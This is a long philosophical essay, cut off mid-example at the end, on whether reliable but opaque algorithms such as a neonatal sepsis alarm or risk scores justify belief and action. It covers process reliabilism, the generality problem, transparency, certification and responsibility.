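# Believing a reliable algorithm and acting on it responsibly

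## The question and the terms it needs

Hospitals, courts and lenders use algorithms that are often right, although nobody can follow how they reach their results. Epistemology, the study of knowledge and of good grounds for belief, deals with whether a record of success entitles a person to believe such an algorithm's output, meaning the classification, score, prediction or recommendation it delivers. Ethics deals with whether the person may then act on that output, especially when a mistake would seriously harm someone else.

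Suppose a ward for premature babies has a sepsis alarm, an algorithm that warns when a baby is developing a bloodstream infection. The alarm catches 90% of infections and stays silent for 95% of uninfected babies, and 2% of the babies have an infection. It goes off for one baby, and no one on the ward can explain why. The physician on duty wants to know whether she may believe the alarm and whether she may act on it.

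Of 1,000 babies, 20 have an infection, and the alarm fires for 18 of them and misses 2. Of the 980 healthy babies, it stays silent for 931 and fires for 49. So 949 outputs in 1,000 are correct, which makes the alarm reliable in the ordinary sense of producing correct outputs most of the time in the conditions of use. Yet only 18 of its 67 warnings, about 27%, are for babies with an infection. Tonight's warning therefore gives the physician grounds to believe that this baby's chance of infection has risen from 2% to about 27%, but not that the baby is infected. That chance may still be ample reason to take a blood sample.

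In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) raise the same two questions about medical diagnosis in general. They ask whether anyone has enough reason to trust a diagnosis if they cannot establish how the algorithm reached it, and how a physician should act on a diagnosis she cannot understand.

### Epistemic opacity

The alarm's condition is usually called epistemic opacity. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the usual definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process relevant to knowledge, which roughly means all the steps that bear on whether its result deserves belief.

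Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time. The same program may be opaque to a physician and clear to the engineer who wrote it, and the physician may come to understand it later. Humphreys therefore added a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if the kind of being they are makes it impossible for them to know all its relevant elements. He thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because they are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce, so that "no human can examine and justify every element" of them.

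Mathematical proof is the standard contrast with algorithms. Humphreys mentions proofs only to make the small point that one mathematician may count a step as part of what justifies a theorem while another finds it trivial enough to leave out. Durán (2025) makes the larger point in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Mathematicians can, and often do, survey a proof by going through the steps that matter, and this justifies them in accepting the theorem. Nobody can do the equivalent with an algorithm of any considerable size.

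Humphreys was writing about simulations, which are hard to follow mostly because they run so many steps so quickly. Machine learning adds another difficulty. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) describes how practitioners try one arrangement of a model after another until one performs well, and even then cannot say why that arrangement did best. A physician could read a printout of every multiplication behind tonight's warning and still not understand the warning any better.

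Durán and Jongsma borrow a classification from Burrell, who distinguishes three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, users' lack of technical training, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself. A better contract might end the secrecy and a course might supply the training, but the sepsis alarm would still be opaque because of the third source.

### What makes a belief justified

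A belief is epistemically justified if it is proper to hold, given the aim of believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. Moral justification, by contrast, concerns whether an action is permissible towards the people it affects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone assessing an action cares about morality or prudence, while someone assessing a belief cares about the pursuit of truth.

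A belief can be true without being justified. Smart and colleagues retell Richard Feldman's example of a novice and an expert bird-watcher who both see a bird land on a branch and correctly believe it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert is matching what she sees against the many birds she remembers. Only the expert's belief is justified, although she could not explain in any detail how she recognised the bird.

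Philosophers disagree about whether a person's belief can be justified if she cannot say how. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is available from her own point of view, typically the reasons she could find on reflection and give if asked. Externalists hold that it can also depend on facts about how the belief came about, even if she doesn't know them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* offers a convenient test for telling the views apart: if two people are exactly alike on the inside, must the same beliefs be justified for both? Internalists answer yes.

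Suppose two wards use the same alarm, and a physician on one ward has had the same training, read the same test results and seen the same warning as a physician on the other. On the second ward, a sensor failed this morning and nobody has noticed. An internalist would say the two physicians are equally justified in believing that their patient's risk has gone up. An externalist who ties justification to reliability would say that only the first physician is justified, though the second has an excellent excuse for believing it.

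"Internal" and "external" justification mean different things in *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) and in the older debate. Durán means internal or external to the algorithm, so showing how the variables inside the alarm produced a warning would be internal justification, and a good test record would be external. In the older debate, a test record that the physician has read and can cite is among her internal reasons.

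### Process reliabilism

Goldman (1979) introduced process reliabilism, the best-known externalist theory, in *What Is Justified Belief?*. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to yield true beliefs. Goldman asked what bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, have in common, and answered that they produce error much of the time. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs, and people ordinarily count those beliefs as justified. The theory also fits the fact that justification comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, because distant glimpses mislead more often.

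On Goldman's account, a physician's belief can be justified and still be false, because the process that produced it need not be perfect. Goldman set no exact threshold for reliability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it presumably well above one half. The physician also does not have to know that the process is reliable or be able to defend the belief. A person who forgot her evidence long ago may still be justified in her belief.

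Goldman, who was not writing about machines, used "process" to mean the operations of a person's own cognitive faculties, a restriction he adopted "with some hesitation". On a strict reading, we assess how the physician forms beliefs in response to the alarm, and the alarm matters because her success in forming true beliefs depends on it. Durán assesses the machine instead. In his computational reliabilism, which he first developed with Formanek for simulations, belief in an output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it.

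The standard objection to Goldman's theory is Laurence BonJour's story of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant with no evidence that he has such a power or that anyone could. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. His belief comes from a reliable process, but it seems unjustified to many people because, from his perspective, it is no better than a hunch. Some externalists accept this verdict and add a further condition to reliability. Others point to cases that support the opposite verdict. Amia Srinivasan describes a dinner guest who picks up subtle cues without noticing them and becomes convinced, rightly, that her host is racist, though she cannot name anything he did. Srinivasan holds that the guest knows he is racist.

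The physician is better placed than Norman if she has seen the alarm's test results. She can then give a respectable reason for believing the warning, which is that 18 of every 67 such warnings are right. But that reason concerns only the alarm's record and doesn't explain what in this baby's condition set it off. A colleague who trusts the alarm only because it hangs on the wall is much closer to Norman, and internalists and externalists will really disagree about this colleague.

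The counts also raise another difficulty, because reliability belongs to types of process and a single warning falls under many types. It is one of the alarm's outputs, which are right about 95% of the time, but it is also one of the alarm's warnings, which are right about 27% of the time if the belief in question is that the baby has an infection. Goldman saw this problem, now known as the generality problem, and said that he could not give a precise rule for choosing the type. The choice is easier for an alarm than for eyesight, because the physician knows which output she has and can ask how often outputs like it are correct.

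### Four senses of responsibility

The question of whether the physician may *act* involves responsibility, which has several meanings. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) sort them in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, drawing on a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Leaving aside legal liability, which varies by jurisdiction, responsibility can mean four things: having caused something, having a duty, being answerable for what happened, and being blameworthy for it.

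Suppose that on another night the alarm misses a baby, the physician does not order the blood test she would otherwise have ordered, and the baby comes to serious harm.

Someone or something *caused* the harm if they were a cause of it, even if not the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest the test that lawyers use, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. The alarm's silence and the physician's omission both meet this test, and the hospital's decision to install the alarm without a second check may well meet it too.

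A *duty* comes with a role and is forward-looking, so the physician has a duty of care to the baby before anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues add that a fair assignment of duties must be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A requirement that the physician personally rule out infection each of the 933 times the alarm stayed silent would probably not be achievable.

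Someone is *answerable* for the harm if it is reasonable to ask them for their reasons. They must have caused the harm, been able in practice to choose otherwise, and been in a position to foresee the consequences. To be *blameworthy*, they must also have fallen short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. So a person can cause harm without being answerable for it, and can be answerable without being blameworthy. Investigators sometimes forget this, and Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advises them to avoid the word "cause" because it sounds so much like blame.

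The alarm can be a cause, and it has a task. Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot have a duty, be answerable or deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act differently. They use "accountability" to mean deserving blame, while Smart and colleagues use it to mean being answerable. In hospitals and courts, the word usually covers both having to explain a decision and bearing the consequences.

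Different questions about a reliable, opaque algorithm turn on different senses of the word:

| Question | Sense of responsibility |
|---|---|
| May the physician act on the output, and how reliable must the alarm be first? | Duty |
| Could anyone have foreseen this failure? | Answerability, which requires foresight |
| Who must find and correct errors, and hear a family's challenge? | Duty |
| Who accounts for a wrong output, and is there a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody meets the conditions? | Answerability, then blame |
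| Does automated advice, or its silence, lead people to stop looking for other evidence (automation bias)? | Causation |
| Is a physician who adopts the output in place of her own judgement still deciding? | Answerability, which requires control |

### The possible answers

One possible answer to the physician is that reliability is enough for both belief and action. Grindrod comes close to this view in *Computational Beliefs*. He argues that beliefs people take from machine-learning algorithms can be justified and true, and that one mark of such beliefs is that they are reasons for action. The view is appealing largely because people act on the outputs of their phones all day. But a belief can be a reason to act without being a sufficient one, and the greater the possible harm, the more justification acting requires beyond the belief itself.

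On a second view, reliability is enough for belief only. Durán and Jongsma defend this view for medicine, arguing that knowledge from a reliable algorithm is necessary but not sufficient to justify a physician's action. Smart and colleagues similarly think that people who use machine learning already treat reliability as sufficient, mostly without noticing, and that they are right to do so for belief. Where an output can lead to someone being kept in prison or denied a loan, Smart and colleagues also require that people be able to contest it and hold the system's designers and users to account. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* sets an earlier requirement. Because an error could have grave moral and legal consequences, people who want to act responsibly must assess whether the system deserves their trust before they assume that a result is correct. The colleague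 who never looked at the alarm's test record might meet Goldman's standard, but he would not meet this requirement.

The remaining answer is that reliability is enough neither for believing the alarm nor for acting on it. A strict internalist will say this about anyone who, like Norman, has no reasons to offer. The closest position in practice is that of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who, Durán and Jongsma report, would exclude black-box algorithms from sensitive fields such as medicine. If she is right, the hospital should not have given the physician a black-box alarm and should look for one whose workings people can follow. Durán and Jongsma reply that the tools for making an algorithm transparent are often opaque themselves, so the physician would face the same question about the explanation that she now faces about the alarm.

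## When a reliable algorithm justifies belief

Durán and Jongsma can defend an alarm that nobody understands because they hold that reliability justifies belief without understanding. Durán and Formanek proposed this theory in *Grounds for trust* (2018) to answer a sceptical argument about computer simulations. They take the "relevant elements" in Humphreys's definition of opacity to be the steps of a justification. If a scientist had to check every step before believing a result, she would hardly ever be justified in believing one.

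Durán and Formanek drop the requirement to check the steps and adapt Goldman's theory instead. In their version, if a person comes to believe a claim about a simulation's results at a given time as a result of a reliable simulation, that person is justified in believing it at that time. Goldman's own formula is the same but covers any claim and any reliable process.

One success proves little about whether a process is reliable. Goldman compares processes to espresso machines. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

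Durán later extended the theory to machine learning and tightened the formula. A person is justified in believing an output *if and only if* a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are true most of the time. The 2026 version of the chapter replaces "algorithm" with "algorithmic system" to include the people and practices around the program. The "only if" is too strong. A physician with an unreliable alarm may still be justified in believing its warning if a blood test has confirmed it. The condition makes more sense for someone whose only evidence is the output.

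Durán also changed what he means by "most of the time." In an earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, he meant the frequency of good outputs. He now means a propensity, which is how the algorithm would perform over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up. An alarm that was right all 20 times in its first week has a perfect frequency, but its propensity is still unknown.

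### How to tell that an algorithm is reliable

Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so hospital staff need signs of it. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of reliability, one of which is verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly computes its mathematical model, and validation compares the program's results with measurements of the world. Verifying the sepsis alarm might reveal an arithmetic mistake, and validating it would mean comparing its warnings with blood cultures.

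Robustness analysis means looking for results on which different models agree. Durán and Formanek give the example of a study in which Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One simulation followed individual people through a realistic network of contacts, while the other divided the population into geographical groups and assumed that people within a group mixed evenly. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second put the infected share of the population 5% to 10% higher because it assumed even mixing. Their agreement is a reason to believe the timing, but a weaker one because both simulations started from the same initial conditions, and an error there would have affected both.

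The other two sources are a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic, but in climate science, where data are scarce, they give it more weight than validation.

Durán calls such signs reliability indicators and, for machine learning, sorts them into three types. One type, *technical performance*, includes accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and the lessons of earlier failures. Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses, had many indicators of unreliability. Its makers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

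*Scientific practice* concerns whether the algorithm uses the concepts, theories and expertise of its field. That expertise can differ from place to place. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations were close to what local clinicians thought best.

The remaining type is the *social construction of reliability*, Durán's term for the debates, trials and replications through which a community accepts or rejects an algorithm's outputs. In 2020, researchers using BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other physicians objected that it might weaken some patients' defences against viruses. The researchers largely accepted this objection, and the debate helped settle which patients the proposal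 applied to.

Durán thinks an algorithm can do well on the first two types and still fall short. Caruana and colleagues studied a neural network that predicted patients' risk from pneumonia and found that it rated people with asthma as low-risk. This was statistically correct, but the network's figures reflected the different care that patients had received. Physicians expected a prediction of how patients would fare if they all received the same care. A physician who took "low risk" to mean "needs less care" would have made a dangerous mistake.

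Durán offers no rule for weighing the indicators or settling conflicts between them, so two careful hospitals could reach opposite conclusions about the same alarm from the same evidence. That is a weakness in a theory meant to tell people when to believe an algorithm, although hospitals disagree about drugs in much the same way.

### Why not look inside?

According to this theory's main rival, transparency, a person is justified in believing an output if someone can show her how the algorithm's variables and functions led to it. For example, a popular tool called LIME fits a simple model around a single prediction. If an algorithm predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

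Durán and Jongsma reply with a regress argument. Suppose an opaque algorithm A classifies skin cancers, and a program P explains A by relating the size, shape and colour of a mole to the diagnosis. A physician looks at P's heat map or decision tree and believes that it shows how A works. But she needs a reason to believe this, because P might leave out variables that matter or group cases in a misleading way, and for all she knows P is as opaque as A. If only transparency can justify her belief, she needs another program to explain P, and then another to explain that one.

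The physician could stop the regress by testing P. If P indicates that colour drove the diagnosis, she can change the colour in the image and see whether A's output changes. But then she trusts P because it has passed a test, which is what a reliabilist would recommend.

The argument is weaker against Rudin, who wants interpretable models *in place of* black boxes. A scoring sheet that adds points for temperature and heart rate does not need a P. Reliabilists face their own regress, because the methods that show an algorithm to be reliable must themselves be reliable. Durán and Formanek give the example of a simulation of residential segregation that starts from random positions. If its random-number generator produces numbers that are not random, nobody should trust the results, however good the rest of the program is. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

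Durán and Jongsma treat transparency as one indicator among others. But they also call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

### A classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán's favourite test case is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no criminal convictions and about 730 of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network classified each face as "criminal" or "non-criminal" from features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of performance, and Wu and Zhang announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

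The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen "criminal" photograph above a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. Durán takes it to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, but a network with that score can still misclassify more than 5% of the photographs. The network did find some difference between the two sets, though. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48%, about as good as tossing a coin.

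Durán holds that nobody is justified in believing that someone is a criminal on this basis, however accurate the network is. Researchers can produce high accuracy by choosing their data and adjusting their settings, and even genuinely accurate predictions can come from a false theory, as when Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of planets while misdescribing how they move. Durán mainly objects that the network has no connection to what anyone knows about crime. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and on social and economic conditions, none of which the network includes. He calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis". Transparency wouldn't help, because it would only reveal which facial measurements led to the label, not whether those measurements have anything to do with crime.

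A reliabilist may not be able to say "however accurate". If a reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are true most of the time, then a network that identified criminals correctly 95% of the time would be reliable, with or without a theory of crime. Durán might mean that the missing theory is *evidence* that the network will fail on new faces. His journal article supports this reading, because it argues that algorithms of this kind are highly prone to rare serious errors. He also allows that a drug-finding system with no built-in theory could justify belief once clinical trials had confirmed its suggestions. If this is his view, he is still a reliabilist, but he would have to accept the face classifier if it kept succeeding.

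The other possibility is that an algorithm without scientific grounds cannot justify belief even if it always succeeds. The phrase "however accurate" suggests this, as does his remark that accuracy includes the correctness of the procedures behind an output. This position is respectable, but it makes justification depend on more than reliability.

I think he could reach his verdict on Wu and Zhang without leaving reliabilism. The score measures agreement with a label, which records that a court convicted someone or that the police wanted them. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, and many offenders are never caught, so an output can match the label and still be false. Also, about 39% of the photographs were labelled "criminal", a far higher share than in most crowds. Suppose the network really did classify 95% of each group correctly, and the police used it on 10,000 people, of whom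 100 had convictions. It would flag 95 of those 100 and 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 16% of the people it flagged would have a conviction. Anyone who believed the flags would usually be wrong, so those beliefs would already be unjustified on Goldman's theory.

### Which process has to be reliable?

The sepsis alarm brings back the generality problem, because its success rate depends on which of its outputs one counts. For the same 1,000 babies as before, the rates are:

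| Process | True beliefs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Believe whatever the alarm indicates | 949 of 1,000 | 94.9% |
| Believe "no infection" when it is silent | 931 of 933 | 99.8% |
| Believe "infection" when it fires | 18 of 67 | 26.9% |
| Believe "no infection" about every baby, with no alarm at all | 980 of 1,000 | 98.0% |

Believing whatever the alarm indicates is a genuine process. If that process determines whether a belief is justified, then a physician who hears tonight's warning and concludes that the baby is infected has a justified belief, even though the odds are nearly three to one that the baby is not infected.

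The last row shows how little an overall rate can mean when a disease is rare. Vandenburgh (2023) makes the same point in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* about a disease that also affects 2% of patients. An algorithm that hardly ever detects the disease will nearly always be right, even if its outputs are almost unrelated to who is ill.

An obvious remedy is to count only cases that resemble the present one in every way the physician knows about. She knows that the alarm fired, so she should use the share of warnings that are true. But suppose she also knows that the baby is one of the smallest on the ward, and that one in ten of the smallest babies has an infection. Suppose too that the alarm detects infections and gives false alarms at the same rates for them as for other babies. Among 1,000 such babies, it fires for 90 of the 100 with an infection and for 45 of the 900 without, so two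 thirds of the warnings are true. Knowing the baby's size changes the belief that the baby is infected from probably false to probably true, even though the alarm is the same.

She could keep adding details, such as the baby's sex, the hour and the make of the sensor, until the type contained only tonight's warning and its success rate was either 0% or 100%. In practice a ward would stop once more detail no longer changed the rate or left too few cases to estimate it. That is sensible, but the ward would then be choosing the process based on what the physician knows, and reliabilism was supposed to make her justification depend on the process, not on what she knows about it.

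Whether the alarm justifies her belief also depends on which belief she forms. In the formula, p can be either "this baby is infected" or "this baby has roughly a 27% chance of infection". If the alarm warns about a healthy baby, only the first belief is false. The alarm can therefore justify the belief about the chance without justifying the belief that the baby is infected.

### Norman's missing reasons

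BonJour's 1980 story about Norman also concerns what the believer knows. Norman is a reliable clairvoyant who has no reason to think he is one. Process reliabilism implies that his clairvoyant belief about the President is justified, and computational reliabilism seems to imply the same about the colleague who trusts the alarm only because it hangs on the wall.

Durán and Formanek avoid this result by adding a second step. They point out that process reliabilism cannot explain why scientists put so much work into verification and validation. So they hold that a method for establishing reliability yields justified belief only if the method is itself justified, a principle that Goldman's theory does without. A researcher may believe a simulation's result without going through its steps. But if she thinks a particular test shows the simulation to be reliable, she must be able to give reasons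 for thinking so.

Norman has no reasons to give for his belief about the President. Suppose he had written down his visions for years and checked each one against the next day's newspaper. With that validation record, his belief would look much more respectable, even though he still had no idea how clairvoyance works. This suggests that people are bothered by Norman's lack of a record, not his lack of an explanation. If so, the case counts more against a bare reliabilism than against one that requires indicators, and it doesn't support a transparency requirement.

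If we accept this reply, reliability is no longer enough. It is also unclear who has to be able to give the reasons. Durán and Formanek write about researchers who vouch for a test, so the colleague by the wall might be justified in his belief but unable to defend it. Michael Schmidt and Heinrich Blatt are stricter in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, where users as well as researchers have a duty to assess a system before trusting it. They call the theory a hybrid because it requires both a reliable process and a user with reasons to think it reliable. The colleague meets only the first requirement, and the physician whose alarm has a failed sensor that nobody has noticed meets only the second.

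### The reader is part of the process

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that Durán and Formanek apply reliability to the wrong process. An algorithm produces an output, but a belief forms only when someone reads and interprets that output, so the process that must be reliable includes the reader.

Their example is a robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may conclude that the object is a door beyond any reasonable doubt. Someone who knows the system's limitations will probably be more cautious. The same output can thus be part of a reliable process in one person and an unreliable one in another, and justify only the first person's belief.

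The mistake could be dangerous. KIARA, a German research project, is developing a rescue robot that maps radiation levels. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so it may not show other kinds of contamination, and gamma rays can hide alpha or beta rays. A police officer who doesn't know this might assume a room is safe because the map shows no radiation there.

A physician on the ward forms beliefs reliably if she takes every warning to mean "about a one in four chance, other things being equal", but not if she takes it to mean "infected". Including the reader therefore removes part of the generality problem. Once we specify who is reading, what she is responding to and what she comes to believe, the 94.9% figure is no longer relevant. We still have to decide whether to count her beliefs about all babies or only about the smallest.

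Durán has since accepted that the process includes both the algorithm and the setting in which people design, use and maintain it. Schmidt and Blatt reply that he does not work out what follows from this. They conclude that there is no single answer to whether a system is trustworthy, because it may be trustworthy for trained users but not for the public. They add that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the moral stakes.

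Hundreds of developers may have contributed to the robot's software, and a police officer has no way of checking their work. Schmidt and Blatt argue that most users, and most people affected by a system, must depend on certifiers. These are institutions that test systems against recognised standards and are themselves open to criticism by experts and the public. The physician's reason for believing the alarm would then be that a body she has good reason to trust has tested it.

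Such a body would have to examine how people use the system as well as how the machine performs. A certificate that gave the alarm's accuracy as 94.9% would be true but would encourage physicians to misread a warning. A physician needs to know what share of warnings are true given her ward's infection rate.

Certifiers also need some of the transparency that Durán hoped to do without. Schmidt and Blatt want developers to give them a "construction model", a document that lists the system's main parts and design choices, the problems the developers expect in use, and what they have done about them. They draw on Alvarado, who thinks in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) that assessors need some idea "of the sources and the nature of possible errors".

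Opacity about errors is one of three challenges that Alvarado raises for the theory. Another is that features inside an artefact are indispensable to its reliability, which is awkward for a theory that looks for indicators of reliability outside it. The third concerns the transmission of warrant, or whether the good standing of methods and experts passes to the algorithm. Suppose that one excellent team builds two alarms and one of them has a hidden fault. The team's expertise is the same for both, so it cannot explain why the good alarm is reliable. Durán has a fair answer for validation, because a test record belongs to the particular alarm that passed. He has a weaker one for expertise and social acceptance, because experts can also build a bad alarm and people can accept it just as easily.

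### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Vandenburgh agrees that a reliable algorithm can justify belief but denies that this makes it trustworthy. An algorithm deserves trust only if its users are in a position to *know* that its outputs are correct, and a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. Suppose someone looks at a clock that has stopped at 8:14, and it happens to be 8:14. Her belief about the time is justified and true, but she doesn't know the time, because she would have believed the same thing if she had looked ten minutes later.

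Vandenburgh's main example, which follows work by DeGrave and colleagues, is a hospital that trains an algorithm to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The X-rays of infected patients come from one public collection and those of uninfected patients from another. The collections happen to differ in how much space is visible above the patients' shoulders, and the algorithm learns to use this difference. It does very well in tests on X-rays from the same collections and worse on new X-rays that look different.

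Vandenburgh holds that an algorithm must be robust to provide knowledge, meaning that its outputs would still have been correct in slightly different circumstances. It must also respond to features that are causally relevant to the disease. Durán can easily accept the robustness requirement. If reliability is a propensity over an appropriate range of cases, an algorithm that fails when patients stand differently was never reliable, even if it scored well on a test.

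The demand for the right features is harder for a reliabilist to accept. If every hospital, through some quirk of practice, always left more space above the shoulders of patients with COVID-19, the algorithm would go on being right. Some reliabilists would see nothing wrong here, because they hold that strange features matter only if they make an algorithm less accurate in use. Vandenburgh compares such cases to a lawsuit over a bus crash in which the only evidence against a company is that it runs 80% of the city's buses. The company is probably responsible, but nobody knows that it is, and a court should not hold it liable on that evidence alone.

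In practice, relying on the wrong features is usually a problem because they stop predicting the outcome. Suppose the sepsis alarm had learned from old records that babies whose physicians order blood tests often have infections. It would look accurate as long as physicians kept noticing infections themselves. Once they began to wait for the alarm before ordering a test, it would fail to go off for the babies who needed it most. Checking which features the alarm uses could reveal this problem before the success rate fell, so even a strict reliabilist has good reason to want such a check.

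Robustness doesn't solve the generality problem either. Timothy Williamson holds that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. In a passage quoted by Baker-Hytch, he concedes that his account also has to specify how similar other cases must be to count. The hospital can test the alarm with a different sensor, on smaller babies or in another town, but someone still has to decide under which of these conditions it should be reliable.

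## Why a justified belief may not justify the act

Suppose the hospital has settled on those conditions, tested the alarm under them and found it reliable. When the alarm goes off, the physician is justified in believing that the baby has about a 27% chance of infection, but she still has to decide whether to start antibiotics.

### Two physicians, one warning

Durán and Jongsma discuss almost exactly this case, an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in preterm babies. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, to prevent an infection that could kill the baby. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because they think the side effects of antibiotics are acceptable only when the infection is certain. Both groups would say they were putting safety first.

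If physicians on the ward treat after every warning, 18 infected babies get antibiotics early and 49 uninfected babies get antibiotics they don't need. Waiting spares the 49 but delays treatment for the 18. Two physicians can agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether to treat immediately, because one is more concerned about the delay and the other about side effects.

A reliable alarm justifies a belief about the baby's condition, but people who share that belief can reasonably act on it in different ways, so something besides the belief must justify the act. Durán and Jongsma think that justification must come from deliberation about values, in which patients take part. Their example is an algorithm that ranks treatments by how much they lengthen life. The ranking could be correct and still put the wrong treatment first for a patient who mainly wants to suffer less. In their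 view, the fault lies in giving her only one option, not in the algorithm's opacity, and a better system would list several suitable treatments with their risks.

One objection is that much of the disagreement may be factual. The physicians may disagree about how often these antibiotics harm a healthy baby, or how much worse an infected baby does if treatment starts six hours later. Good studies could answer both questions, and many of the physicians might then agree. The hospital could even give the algorithm a weight for each harm and have it recommend "treat" or "wait". If its recommendations were reliable, a physician who justifiably believed one would seem to have all the justification she needed to act on it.

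Durán and Jongsma reply that nobody has found a convincing way for an algorithm to make such trade-offs by itself. It is also unclear what "reliable" would mean for an algorithm that did. The hospital can check a warning against a blood culture, but a culture can't show whether treating was right. The hospital could only check the recommendations against the weights it had chosen, and someone would still have to defend those weights to the parents.

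The argument succeeds, but it proves less than it may seem to, because it applies just as well to a transparent alarm or an ordinary blood test. Durán and Jongsma themselves say that physicians must interpret clinical findings whatever the method. Their claim that justified belief is *necessary* for acting also needs qualifying. A physician who gives antibiotics when the chance of infection is 27% doesn't believe that the baby is infected, yet she may be acting rightly. She needs a justified belief about the chance of infection, and how high that chance must be depends on how much harm would come from treating a healthy baby or failing to treat an infected one.

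### What a prisoner can demand

Smart and colleagues argue that some decisions need more than a reliable output and a sensible weighing of harms. They start with a case where these are enough. An algorithm trained on millions of pictures of birds may be right more often than Feldman's expert bird-watcher. If her belief that a bird is a flycatcher is justified even though she can't say how she recognises it, the algorithm's opacity shouldn't stop someone from being justified in believing its output.

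Smart and colleagues argue that a risk score's reliability does not morally justify using it to help keep a man in prison. Courts, hospitals and banks have elaborate rules for decisions this serious, and Smart and colleagues draw their requirements for moral justification from those rules. The decision must be *defeasible*, meaning that new information could overturn it, and *contestable*, meaning that the person it affects can challenge it. Someone must also be *accountable* for it and able to show how it fits the moral constraints of the setting. They also hold that a black box meets none of these requirements. The prisoner cannot present extenuating circumstances to the model, and the model cannot factor them in unless someone retrains it. Smart and colleagues conclude that institutions must surround the score with human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper".

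Opacity hides how a model's inputs lead to its score, not what the inputs are, so Smart and colleagues go too far when they write that the inputs are not contestable because the model is opaque. A prisoner who finds someone else's burglary in his file can ask the court to correct the file and run the model again. That won't help him if the burglary was his but he committed it at sixteen, under threat from an older brother, and the model has no input for threats. In that case he needs a person to listen to him.

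People are often no better than algorithms at giving reasons. A judge may be unable to say why one defendant struck her as dangerous. Zerilli and colleagues, whom Durán and Jongsma cite, deny that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions, and they object to holding algorithms to a higher standard. Smart and colleagues are in a more awkward position to answer this objection, because they defended the algorithm by pointing to the bird-watcher's inability to explain herself.

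They could reply that a decision can be open to challenge even if nobody can explain it. If a companion points out that the bird's beak is the wrong colour for a flycatcher, the expert can look again and change her mind, although she still can't say how she recognises flycatchers. A judge can likewise consider a fact that no form has a box for. But this makes her more open to challenge than the model only if she sometimes changes a ruling because of what a prisoner tells her.

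A reliabilist objects instead that the wrapper could be part of the reliable process, since Durán already includes the people around the program. If hearings catch mistakes, a system with hearings is more reliable than the model alone, and nobody needs a separate moral requirement to explain why courts should hold them.

Suppose a court uses 1,000 scores, 50 of which are wrong. Appeals correct 10 of the wrong scores and spoil 10 of the right ones, so the court is equally accurate with or without them. If only reliability mattered, the court could abolish appeals and save the money. Many people would feel it still owed each prisoner a hearing. Smart and colleagues have to agree, since they hold that accuracy is not enough for some decisions.

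They support this mainly by pointing to existing institutions, which may have developed just because appeals usually catch mistakes. They also cite Binns and colleagues, who found that people apply ideas of justice to algorithmic decisions much as they do to human ones. That is evidence of what people expect, but doesn't establish that they have a right to it. The argument is therefore most persuasive to anyone who already thinks a person facing prison should have a hearing, regardless of how that affects the error rate.

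### Knowing a diagnosis only from someone else

Someone can know something and still seem the wrong person to say it. Lackey (2011) argues this in *Assertion and Isolated Second-Hand Knowledge* with a story about Matilda, an oncologist with fifteen years' experience. Her patient Derek has had severe abdominal pain, and his scans arrive on her day off. Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Just before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, but not to explain the reasons for it. Matilda then gives Derek the diagnosis, which is correct.

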